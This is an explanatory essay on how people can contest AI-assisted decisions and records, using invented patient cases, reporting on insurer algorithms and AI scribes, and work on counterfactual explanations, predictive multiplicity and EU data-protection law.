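# How much explanation people need to contest an AI-assisted decision

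## What it means to contest an AI-assisted decision

Insurers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people. A system may predict how long a patient will need care, score a loan application or pick out benefit claims for checking. Clinics also use AI to draft documents, such as the note a doctor files after an appointment. An *AI-assisted decision* is a decision about a person in which someone used an AI output, whether or not a human had the final say. An *AI-assisted record* is a document about a person that an AI system drafted in whole or in part. To *contest* either is to argue that it is wrong and that somebody should review, correct or reverse it.

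A person needs evidence to contest a decision, and the other side usually holds most of it. The *decision maker*, the organisation that uses the AI system and answers for the decision, has the case file and the system's output. The model may belong to a vendor who treats it as a trade secret. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of this material a person must see to contest a decision, and about whether it must include an explanation of how the model works internally.

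### Two cases

Two invented patients, Marian Holt and Peter Lund, show what such a challenge involves.

Holt is 82 and lives alone. After an operation on a broken hip, she moves into a nursing home for rehabilitation. Her insurer enters her details into a model, which compares her with past patients and predicts a 14-day recovery. On day 15 the insurer stops paying. In a letter signed by an employee, the insurer says she no longer needs daily skilled care, without mentioning the model. Two days earlier, her physiotherapist had noted that she could not get from her bed to the toilet without help.

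Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported similar cases in March 2023, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. An algorithm from the company NaviHealth estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, although she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Dolores Millam's doctor had ordered her to stay off a broken leg for at least six weeks, but her insurer's algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. Judges later ruled in favour of both women.

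Lund takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. At a routine appointment, he mentions that he has stopped taking a painkiller. The clinic's AI scribe, software that records consultations and drafts the notes, wrongly records that he has stopped the blood thinner. His doctor skims the draft and signs it. Lund has not been refused anything, but the next clinician who opens his file may restart a drug he is already taking or prescribe another that is dangerous alongside it.

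This case has real counterparts too. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found invented drug use in a medical letter. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes from three scribes on the market, includes a consultation in which the patient answered a question about allergies and the doctor prescribed a drug, but the note didn't mention allergies. In another, the scribe changed the patient's "yesterday" to a specific calendar date. These last two examples come from a research set of mock consultations, so they show what the products can get wrong but little about harm to patients.

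### Who has to answer which question

Several people may take part in a dispute like Holt's or Lund's, and they need evidence for different questions.

| Role | In the two cases | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Holt; Lund | Is something wrong here, and can I show enough of it to get a review? |
| Treating clinician | The nursing home's doctor; the doctor who signed Lund's note | Does this output or record fit my patient, and what in the chart shows that it does or does not? |
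| Lawyer or other representative | A legal aid lawyer for Holt; a relative or patient advocate for Lund | Which rule does the error break, and which documents prove it? |
| Reviewer | The judge who hears Holt's appeal; the clinic's records office | On the evidence, should the decision or record stand, and if not, what should replace it? |
| Auditor | A regulator or outside expert who examines the insurer's model or the scribe | Does the system make this kind of error across many people? |

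One person can hold two roles. Lund's doctor signed the faulty note and is also the clinician best placed to correct it, so the conversation may be awkward. An audit can find a serious fault in a system without changing any individual decision, whereas a reviewer has the power to change the decision or record, or at least to recommend a change.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

People who ask for an "explanation" of a decision may want different things from it. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) separate three such purposes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. On their narrow account, a decision is contestable when the affected person gets information that can serve as a basis for demanding its revocation. They use "revocation" loosely, to include review, correction, reconsideration or a fresh run of the procedure.

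*Recourse* is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The applicant assumes the rejection was sound and plans around it. Someone who contests a decision looks back at it and suspects an error. This makes the relationship adversarial, because an institution that exposes its own mistake may lose trust or face a liability claim.

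Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also distinguish recourse from contestation by the facts behind the decision. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant. If she would have defaulted, recourse helps her change both her situation and the bank's decision. If she would have repaid, the bank's decision is wrong and her situation doesn't need to change.

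Recourse would do little for either patient. Holt could most reliably get a longer prediction by becoming sicker, and Lund has a false statement to remove rather than a better result to earn. Yet Freiesleben and colleagues point out that research on explainable AI has concentrated on recourse. They attribute the neglect of contestability mainly to the lack of a clear formal definition, and add that decision makers have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions.

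*Justification* concerns the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it may affect, including whether it is reliable, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether the institution should be using it at all. Experts produce the evidence through testing, documentation and monitoring, and the burden of proof lies with developers and decision makers. In a contest, Huang and Grote note, the affected person has to find the error. If a model is right 95% of the time, that person has to argue that he or she is probably among the other 5%. So when Holt's insurer answers her appeal by citing the model's good average accuracy, it gives the kind of answer an auditor would need and doesn't address whether the model was wrong about her. Holt can win without showing that the model is bad in general.

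Other writers use "contestability" more broadly, to include much of what Huang and Grote call justification. Huang and Grote separate the two because information that supports a model's use across a population may be useless to one person contesting one decision. That seems right for Holt and Lund, although an individual's case sometimes depends on evidence about many people. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a $365,000 settlement in 2023 between the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the company iTutorGroup. The commission could compare many applicants' results to show that the company's hiring software filtered out older people, while a single rejected teacher would have had only their own result.

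### How much evidence is enough

Huang and Grote distinguish two thresholds for evidence. Evidence of possible error meets the *trigger standard* if it is enough to require a review, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition uses the trigger standard, so evidence is compelling if it shows a serious possibility of error. How much evidence this takes depends on the laws and customs of the setting.

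The physiotherapist's note should meet a trigger standard on its own. It conflicts with the insurer's letter on the point that decides coverage, and Holt can produce it without knowing that a model exists. She will probably need more to have the refusal overturned, such as the nursing home's daily records from around the cut-off and the coverage rule they satisfy. In Lund's case, a pharmacy record showing that he collected the blood thinner last week is reason enough to recheck the note from his appointment. It doesn't prove that he takes the drug, because people don't always take the medicines they collect. It also doesn't establish what he told the doctor, though a recording of the appointment would.

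The lower threshold protects people who start with almost no information. If an insurer required proof strong enough to overturn a refusal before it would reopen the file, the patients who most needed to see the file would never see it. Freiesleben and colleagues focus on the higher threshold. They look for evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision, such as proof that the decision relied on wrong facts about the person.

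Once a review is under way, the challenger may not have to prove the whole case. Ross and Herman report that the judge in Millam's appeal found the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to a patient who was still "a safety risk". The judge in Walter's case called her insurer's decision "at best, speculative". In Ross and Herman's account, neither ruling was based on a fault in the algorithm.

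### Evidence from outside the model

Huang and Grote deliberately write "information" where others write "explanation". A figure for the model's uncertainty about Holt, for example, would not explain the decision but could help her case. They also do not require the information to describe the model's internal logic. People can learn how a model behaves by changing the input data (the facts about the person that the system used) and watching the output. Counterfactual explanations, which state what change in those facts would have changed the result, do not require access to the model's internal workings.

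The fault may also lie outside the model. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or because it is out of date. Examining the model would not be an efficient way to discover this, but the bank could find the error by showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct. Lund is in a similar position, since a perfect account of how the scribe generates text would not tell him what he said in the consulting room.

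Stewart distinguishes two questions, "Why this decision?" and "Was it correct?" A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an answer to the first question but still cannot check the score. Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none.

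These figures cannot establish that access helps people win. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, because strong cases attract good lawyers, who obtain documents. Stewart also did all the coding alone and, in borderline cases, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. This adds to the problem, because people with a specific claim would be expected to do better anyway. The cases do support the more modest conclusion that few people have won while the system stayed wholly opaque to them.

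A challenge backed by good evidence can also fail because there is nowhere to bring it. Huang and Grote call information only "a basis" for a demand because the demand depends on legal and institutional backing. According to Stewart, this backing can be missing because there is no forum for an appeal, the forum has no clear standards, or a successful challenge leads to no correction. In all six of the collection's disputes about online platforms, the challengers had full access to the evidence but lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

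### When a human has the final say

For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that the system decides alone. They concede that this is often unrealistic, and that a decision is harder to challenge when a human has the final say, because the affected person then also has to understand what the human did with the system's output.

Suppose the insurer's form wrongly listed Holt as living with a daughter, so the model predicted fewer days. The error is then in the output, and her input data will show it. If instead 14 days was a fair average for patients like her, but the employee treated it as a deadline and never opened the physiotherapist's note, the error is in how the employee used the output. To prove that, her lawyer needs the employee's instructions and a log of what the employee read before signing. Both errors may have occurred. The employee may also have noticed a model error and corrected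 for it, so a flawed output does not by itself prove a flawed decision.

Decision makers and their critics often disagree about how much the human decided. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that its tool was a guide and that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations. But records they obtained show that a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before Walter's denial, to support the view that she no longer qualified for coverage. In their entry for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT's reporters say that NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not stay close to the projections risked dismissal. If that is accurate, an employee's signature on a refusal is weak evidence of independent judgement, and staff targets should be among the documents a lawyer requests.

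A lawyer contesting a decision may first have to find out that an algorithm made a prediction. Christine Huberty, who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

In Lund's case, the scribe made the error and the doctor let it through. Once the doctor has signed, the note counts as the doctor's statement, and a later reader may be unable to tell which sentences a human wrote. Lund does not need to establish who was at fault to have the note corrected, but an auditor who wants to prevent similar errors does.

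### Where the idea comes from

The word "contestability" entered AI research through software for professionals. In *Designing Contestability* (2017), Hirsch and colleagues described an automated tool for assessing and training psychotherapists, and argued that its users should be able to challenge its judgements. Their recommendations included letting an expert trace a summary score back to its parts and record disagreement with the system. This advice to designers concerned the people who would work with a tool, and left open what a patient could demand afterwards.

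The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), in April 2016. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and "to contest the decision". The article does not list the information a person needs to contest a decision, and on its face it would not cover Holt's refusal, which an employee signed. EU data protection law may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on a proposal to simplify it.

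In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) tried to fill in what a right to contest means in medicine. They argued that a bare right to say "I disagree" does not help anyone. They proposed that an AI diagnosis is explainable enough when the patient can contest it effectively, which they say requires information about data, bias, performance and the division of labour between the system and the professionals. This is more than a statement that a machine reached the diagnosis from health data, but much less than a model whose every calculation a human could retrace, so they maintain that the requirement does not reduce accuracy. Because they include the division of labour, their account also applies when a clinician makes the final decision.

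Huang and Grote would count some items on Ploug and Holm's list, such as how developers tested a system for bias, as justification. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Ploug and Holm themselves think it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis merely because the system might perform poorly. A more serious limit is that they assume health care decisions serve the patient's interest. They accept that people may have a claim to more information than the list contains where interests conflict, as in credit or the law. Lund and his doctor both want an accurate note. Holt's insurer, however, saves money when she goes home, and in that respect her dispute is more like a refused loan than a doubtful diagnosis.

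## Which evidence shows which kind of error

Before asking the insurer for documents, Holt's lawyer has to decide what kind of mistake to look for, because evidence that proves one kind may be useless for another. Most challenges to an AI-assisted decision rest on one of five grounds.

| Ground of challenge | Example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The insurer's form lists Holt as living with a daughter | Proof of the true fact, and a rerun in which the correction changes the result |
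| Missing facts | The model had no field for the physiotherapist's finding | The fact itself, and a reason why it changes the answer |
| Unreliable prediction | Other models, as accurate as the insurer's, disagree about Holt | A count of how many decide the other way (this proves that the prediction is unstable, not that it is wrong) |
| Poor fit to an unusual case | A second illness slows a patient's healing, so the usual pattern for hip operations does not apply | Evidence that whatever explains the pattern is absent in this patient |
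| Forbidden reason | The model would have predicted a longer stay for a man with the same file | A test that changes only that characteristic and gets a different result, and a rule against using it |

Lund's complaint is simpler because a false statement in a medical note, unlike a prediction, can be disproved from the source material. But once another system reads his chart, the false statement becomes wrong input data.

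### Three versions of one decision

Freiesleben and colleagues analyse errors by separating three decisions about the same person. Let y be what the decision maker wants to know but usually cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let x be the person's true details and z the details on file. The true probability that y = 1 for someone with details x is p(x), and q is the model's estimate of it. The decision maker chooses a threshold, t.

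- Normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1, otherwise refuse.
- Epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > t, otherwise refuse.
- Actual decision: approve if q(z) > t, otherwise refuse.

The normatively correct decision is the one that serves the decision maker's own aim, and a bank that could see the future would always make it. The epistemically correct decision is the best anyone could make with the chosen details and the chosen tolerance for error. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model estimates badly or the file contains mistakes. Calling a decision normatively correct is not a moral judgment, so a person who thinks the aim or the threshold is unjust needs a different argument.

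In Holt's case, let y = 1 if she still needs daily skilled care on day 15, and suppose the insurer pays when the probability that y = 1 is above 0.5. If 40% of patients with her recorded details still need care on that day, p(x) is 0.40 and stopping payment is epistemically correct. But it is normatively wrong, because Holt is one of the 40%. A better model could not correct this error without more information about her.

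Holt can also argue directly about y, because a nurse can see on day 15 whether she can get out of bed. A borrower who was refused a loan can rarely do this, since the bank never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank four claims that a challenger might establish, from the strongest reason for reversing a decision to the weakest. "Nearby" means within a chosen distance of the person's details.

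| Level | Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person | Facts the system did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the person's true details | Wrong input data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some nearby set of details | A counterfactual or an Anchor, plus a sound rule of thumb |
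| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some nearby set of details | A LIME explanation, plus a sound rule of thumb |

If the file is accurate, an epistemic error implies an error somewhere nearby, which implies an inaccurate probability there. The reverse implications do not hold. Normative and epistemic errors do not imply each other. Holt's refusal is normatively wrong but epistemically correct. Conversely, a bank might misjudge an applicant's details and still be right to refuse her, because she later loses her job.

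### What counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show

Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are standard tools for describing how a model behaves on cases similar to one person's. None of them identifies an error by itself, so the challenger also has to point out that the model breaks a rule of thumb about how such decisions should be made. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that little follows from such a violation, even if the rule of thumb is correct.

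In a simplified example of the problem from their proofs, each applicant has a single detail, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The bank approves applicants whose estimated probability is above 0.5, so it should approve everyone with x above 0.5. But its faulty model estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so the estimate rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls to 0. As a result, the bank approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

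Counterfactual explanations can be checked against the rule of thumb that people with nearly identical details should get the same decision. In a public set of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. If the rule holds, one of those two decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. In the toy model, the bank refuses an applicant at 0.20 and approves one at 0.26, when it should have refused both. The refused applicant can correctly point to the other's approval as evidence of an error, but correcting that error wouldn't change her own refusal.

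The German example is deliberately extreme. The researchers let a decision tree grow without limit and then picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants. The tree was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone. The rule of thumb can also fail, because a lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the person's details, records the model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula gives each detail a weight, which is positive if raising that detail raises the output near the person's actual values. As a rule of thumb, a higher income should not hurt an applicant and a larger loan request should not help, other things being equal. For the same German applicant, LIME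 gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614, so a larger request helped.

If larger loans are actually riskier, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere near this applicant. The proof requires the line to fit the model closely enough that its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of that one detail's contribution to the line. Even then, a wrong probability doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. In the toy model, the estimate falls as x rises around x = 0.60, when it should rise, and at x = 0.55 it is 0.90 instead of 0.55. Yet the bank correctly approves everyone with x between 0.50 and 0.70.

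An *Anchor* is a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision for cases similar to the person's. In the German data, one Anchor combines a certain checking-account status with a loan duration above 31.5, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who matched it. A challenger can compare this Anchor with a rule of thumb that certain facts, such as sufficient savings, are reason enough for approval. Ten training applicants met the conditions of both the Anchor and the researchers' savings rule, so the model conflicts with that rule. In the toy model, the Anchor is "approve between 0.25 and 0.75", and a sound rule would be "refuse below 0.5". The conflict reveals the wrong approval of an applicant at 0.49 but doesn't affect the correct approval of one at 0.55.

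This result depends on the applicant at 0.55 falling outside the rule of thumb. If a rule has no exceptions and covers the applicant, it shows that she was wrongly refused, and she doesn't need the Anchor. Such rules are rare in lending, where heavy debts can outweigh a very high salary. An insurer's written coverage rule may come closer to having no exceptions, and Holt's lawyer would do better to cite it directly.

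Most models make errors somewhere, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these explanations cannot justify reversing a decision. Their conclusion concerns the overturn standard. Under the lower trigger standard, the German applicant has a decent case, because a bank that would have approved a request for 38 more has good reason to look at her file again.

### Wrong data and missing facts

Evidence that the input data were wrong can show that the decision was wrong too. Suppose the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are correct. If an applicant proves that her true details are x rather than z, and the model decides differently on x, then the decision based on z was wrong. The decision maker can reject this conclusion only by denying that its model decides correctly on correct inputs.

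The person contesting the decision has to show both that a detail is wrong and that correcting it changes the output, since some fields hardly affect the result. For the second part, she has to be able to run the model again on the corrected details (a what-if query). For Holt, whose model predicts a number of days, a rerun that moved the prediction from 14 days to 19 would show that the insurer stopped too early even by its own tool. Freiesleben and colleagues list typical errors: an out-of-date employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, or public records that belong to someone with the same name. Applicants usually know only the details they entered themselves, so they cannot spot most of these errors.

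A person who relies on missing facts may accept that the model correctly handled the details it had, but she adds facts it didn't have. A student accused of cheating, for example, can produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if adding them to the old details changes the epistemically correct decision. Holt's physiotherapist supplied evidence of this kind. Perhaps 40% of patients with Holt's recorded details still need skilled care on day 15, but the share might be 90% among those who could not reach the toilet without help on day 13.

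This rests on a principle the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947, that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a version of it for decisions. The best possible predictor of y using both the old details and the new facts makes, on average, no more mistakes than the best one using the old details alone.

The theorem compares two ideal predictors that an insurer doesn't have. Without a model that can take in any fact a patient brings, somebody has to judge how much the fact matters, and the patient has to explain why it matters enough to change the decision. Patients also tend to submit only the facts that help them, so a reviewer who wants the benefit the theorem describes should ask for the nursing home's complete daily records rather than rely on one note. Even then, nobody can show some mistakes at the time of the decision,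 such as denying a loan to an applicant who would repay it because she is about to win the lottery.

### When equally good models disagree

Some of the choices a developer makes when training a model are arbitrary, such as the random seed that starts the process. Another equally careful run could have produced a model with the same overall accuracy that decides some individual cases differently. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

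Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and an expert then builds 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, 30 of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70 are wrong. So whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the 100 misjudge her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

Probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about this person ≥ the smaller of the share that approves and the share that refuses.

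The lower bound here, 0.30, is an average over the models the bank might have chosen, so it does not mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The bank chose a model that refuses her. If refusal was correct, the only models in error are the 30 that would have approved her, and the bank used none of them. If approval was correct, every model that refuses her is wrong, including the bank's. The expert cannot tell from the count which of these is true. To estimate the probability that this refusal is wrong, the expert would need other evidence about whether she is a good risk.

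The theorem also assumes that the input data are correct and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the bank's model to the others. A bound of 0 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all 100 models could refuse her because they all lack the same fact. Small samples of models also understate disagreement. If half the possible models would approve someone and half would refuse them, the true bound is 0.50, but an expert who trains only two models will get 0.25 on average, because the two will agree half the time.

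Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. This seems too strong for a 70 to 30 split, since most of the models support the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) claims only that a borrower may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, which fits the trigger standard. The next step also depends on why the models disagree. If every model's estimate is close to the threshold, one additional fact could decide the case. If the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, the bank has little basis for a confident prediction about this person, however accurate its model is on average.

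Someone has to build the other models, and how they do it affects the count. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same measure, the minority's share of the models, and call it a person's *conflict ratio*, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Their method is to find the best model, retrain it many times with different settings, random seeds and resampled training data, and keep every version whose accuracy is within a set margin of the best.

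Resampling the training data can reveal disagreement between models that repeated training on the same data misses. In an artificial data set where half the cases had a true conflict ratio of 0.5, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 records and missed much of the disagreement. With only 200 models, each trained on its own random draw of 800 records, they came close to the true ratio. Tests on US survey data about employment supported the same conclusion. A bank that varies only the random seed is therefore likely to report more agreement than there is.

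The margin can distort the count in the other direction. In the employment test, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate. A bank could fairly object that the models in the applicant's favour were the weaker ones. Her expert should therefore report the margin and the resampling method along with the count.

How much similarly accurate models disagree about individuals varies in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built many similarly accurate models from the records of about 17,500 releases, and the models agreed about individuals far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest.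 All of them were simple scoring formulas with whole-number weights, in which worse indicators could never lower the risk score, so more flexible models might disagree more.

Singh and Castillo propose that where the models differ, the prison should give each inmate the lowest risk level that any of them assigns. Under the equivalent rule for loans, the applicant with 30 approvals out of 100 would get the loan. This removes the arbitrariness by giving the person the benefit of the doubt, but somebody else bears the consequences when the favourable models are wrong. The prisons would class more people who go on to reoffend as low risk than any single model in the set would, and an external audit had already found that RisCanvi misses many reoffenders.

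### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) did much to popularize counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works.

A counterfactual used this way can be good evidence for a challenge. If she earns £50,000, she knows that the bank has the wrong figure and can prove it with her payslip. The limits that Freiesleben and colleagues establish do not affect this use, because the counterfactual only shows her where to look, and she does not infer an error from the model's odd behaviour. Wachter and colleagues consider this especially valuable when a decision maker holds tens of thousands of items about a person. She has a right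 to correct mistakes, but without knowing which items mattered she would have to check them all.

A counterfactual can also reveal a forbidden reason. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For both black students, who had below-average predictions, the answer included being white. This shows that their predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts that the result depended on. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, although the same network made their predictions. Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on race does not by itself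 prove illegal discrimination, since the law may allow a justification.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Huang and Grote are less hopeful, because a single decision has many true counterfactuals and most of them are useless for a challenge. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. The complaint was that the hiring algorithm relied on personality tests that screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Behm would need to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. It might also be true that more work experience or a PhD would have got him one, but knowing that would not help him in court.

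Even with the right counterfactual, Behm would still have to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little bearing on how well he did the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such reports, so an employer cannot decide in advance which explanation will be useful to everyone.

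Software usually picks the counterfactual that requires the smallest change. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who would have got a job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but they argue that he should be free to rely on the other counterfactual, because it shows that the employer used a characteristic it is not allowed to use. Checking for all such cases means testing combinations of characteristics, because a black woman might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accepted if both were. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

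Even a complete set of tests will miss some forbidden reasons. If race is not among the model's inputs, nobody can change it and rerun the model, but the result may still depend on race through a stand-in such as a postcode in a segregated city. To prove this, a challenger would need to compare results across many people.

The decision maker usually picks the counterfactual, and its interests conflict with the challenger's. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for the practice of choosing true explanations that suit the institution. An employer could tell Kenji about the year of experience and never mention race. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives an example from lending. A bank that tells an applicant what would have won her a loan must also choose an interest rate for that hypothetical loan, and it could choose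 the most profitable one.

A technical setting can also determine the choice without anyone noticing, as the law school test shows. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under one measure of the size of a change, the student needed an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 to raise it. Under another, the grades could stay the same but the exam score had to rise to 34.9. Changing only the measure, with the same student and network, moved the apparent problem from the grades to the exam.

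*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) generalises this worry. A complex model's output has no single correct explanation, so a decision maker that wants to avoid challenges can produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without tampering with the explanation software. A challenger should therefore use an explanation the decision maker selected only as a starting point for investigation. If it doesn't mention race or illness, that is not evidence that they played no part in the decision. Huang and Grote propose letting affected people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, ideally with help from a case worker who knows the field.

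In their second case, a model fits most people but not a patient called Yaojun. A hospital's model predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that the risk would not be high if he were not vegan. For most people the pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Once he sees from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, he can use his diagnosis to explain why it doesn't hold for him. The diagnosis may be what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Yaojun could have submitted it without the counterfactual, but he might not have realised that it mattered. Making the argument also requires a good deal of knowledge about iron, diet and anaemia, so many patients would need a clinician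 to make it for them.

Some people have unusual cases but can't point to a single fact like Yaojun's diagnosis. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that they should not have to prove that the model was wrong about them. When the risk of harm is high, the decision maker should not presume that its rule suits the person. Whether the decision maker respected the person's right to be an exception depends on how far it considered the individual, how uncertain the prediction was and how much harm a mistake would do. On this view, Holt could object that the insurer applied an average to a woman who lives alone and cannot reach the toilet without help. The argument supports a closer look at her case but does not establish how many days of care she needs.

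Huang and Grote answer the claim that counterfactuals help people find data errors with the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application failed because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that her actual ratio is already below it. But the bank might just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would tell her nothing about the error. She would find it more reliably by checking the whole record.

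The better method depends mostly on the length of the file. Nobody can check tens of thousands of items, so a counterfactual is a sensible place to start with a file that long. But many decision models use far fewer. The German credit data contain 20 details about each applicant, and RisCanvi uses 43 about each inmate. A person could check a list that short in an evening. To check a calculated item such as her ratio, Aisha would also need the income and debts behind it, because the bank may have recorded both correctly and used the wrong formula.

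## Getting notice, reasons and personal data from the decision maker

Once Holt's lawyer knows what kinds of error to look for, he or she can ask the insurer for evidence. The insurer's letter did not mention a model, so the lawyer first has to ask whether one was used. The lawyer can then request the data it used, the reasons for the result, and a review by somebody with authority to change that result. EU law has detailed general rules for requests like this. They would help Holt only if she lived in the EU, but the leading case under them shows what a good answer contains and how long an organisation can avoid giving one.

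### What a person can ask for under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation whether it is using their personal data and get a copy of that data, whether or not AI played any part in a decision. This right of access also covers personal data that the organisation produced itself, such as a credit score.

If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to disclose this and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require it to supply the same information without a request, though people can easily miss a sentence in a long privacy notice.

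These extra duties depend on Article 22, which restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A contract, the person's explicit consent, or a law with suitable safeguards can permit such a decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, the organisation also needs safeguards and either the person's explicit consent to use that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

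Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation from either company, because the bank had never seen the calculation and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

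Under this ruling, an employee's signature would not necessarily defeat a request from Holt. If a vendor predicted 14 days and the insurer's staff nearly always followed its predictions, her lawyer could argue that the prediction was the decision. The lawyer would need evidence of how staff used the predictions, such as their targets or how often they departed from a prediction. The argument is less certain if the insurer built the model itself, because SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another.

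### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading ruling on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

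CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

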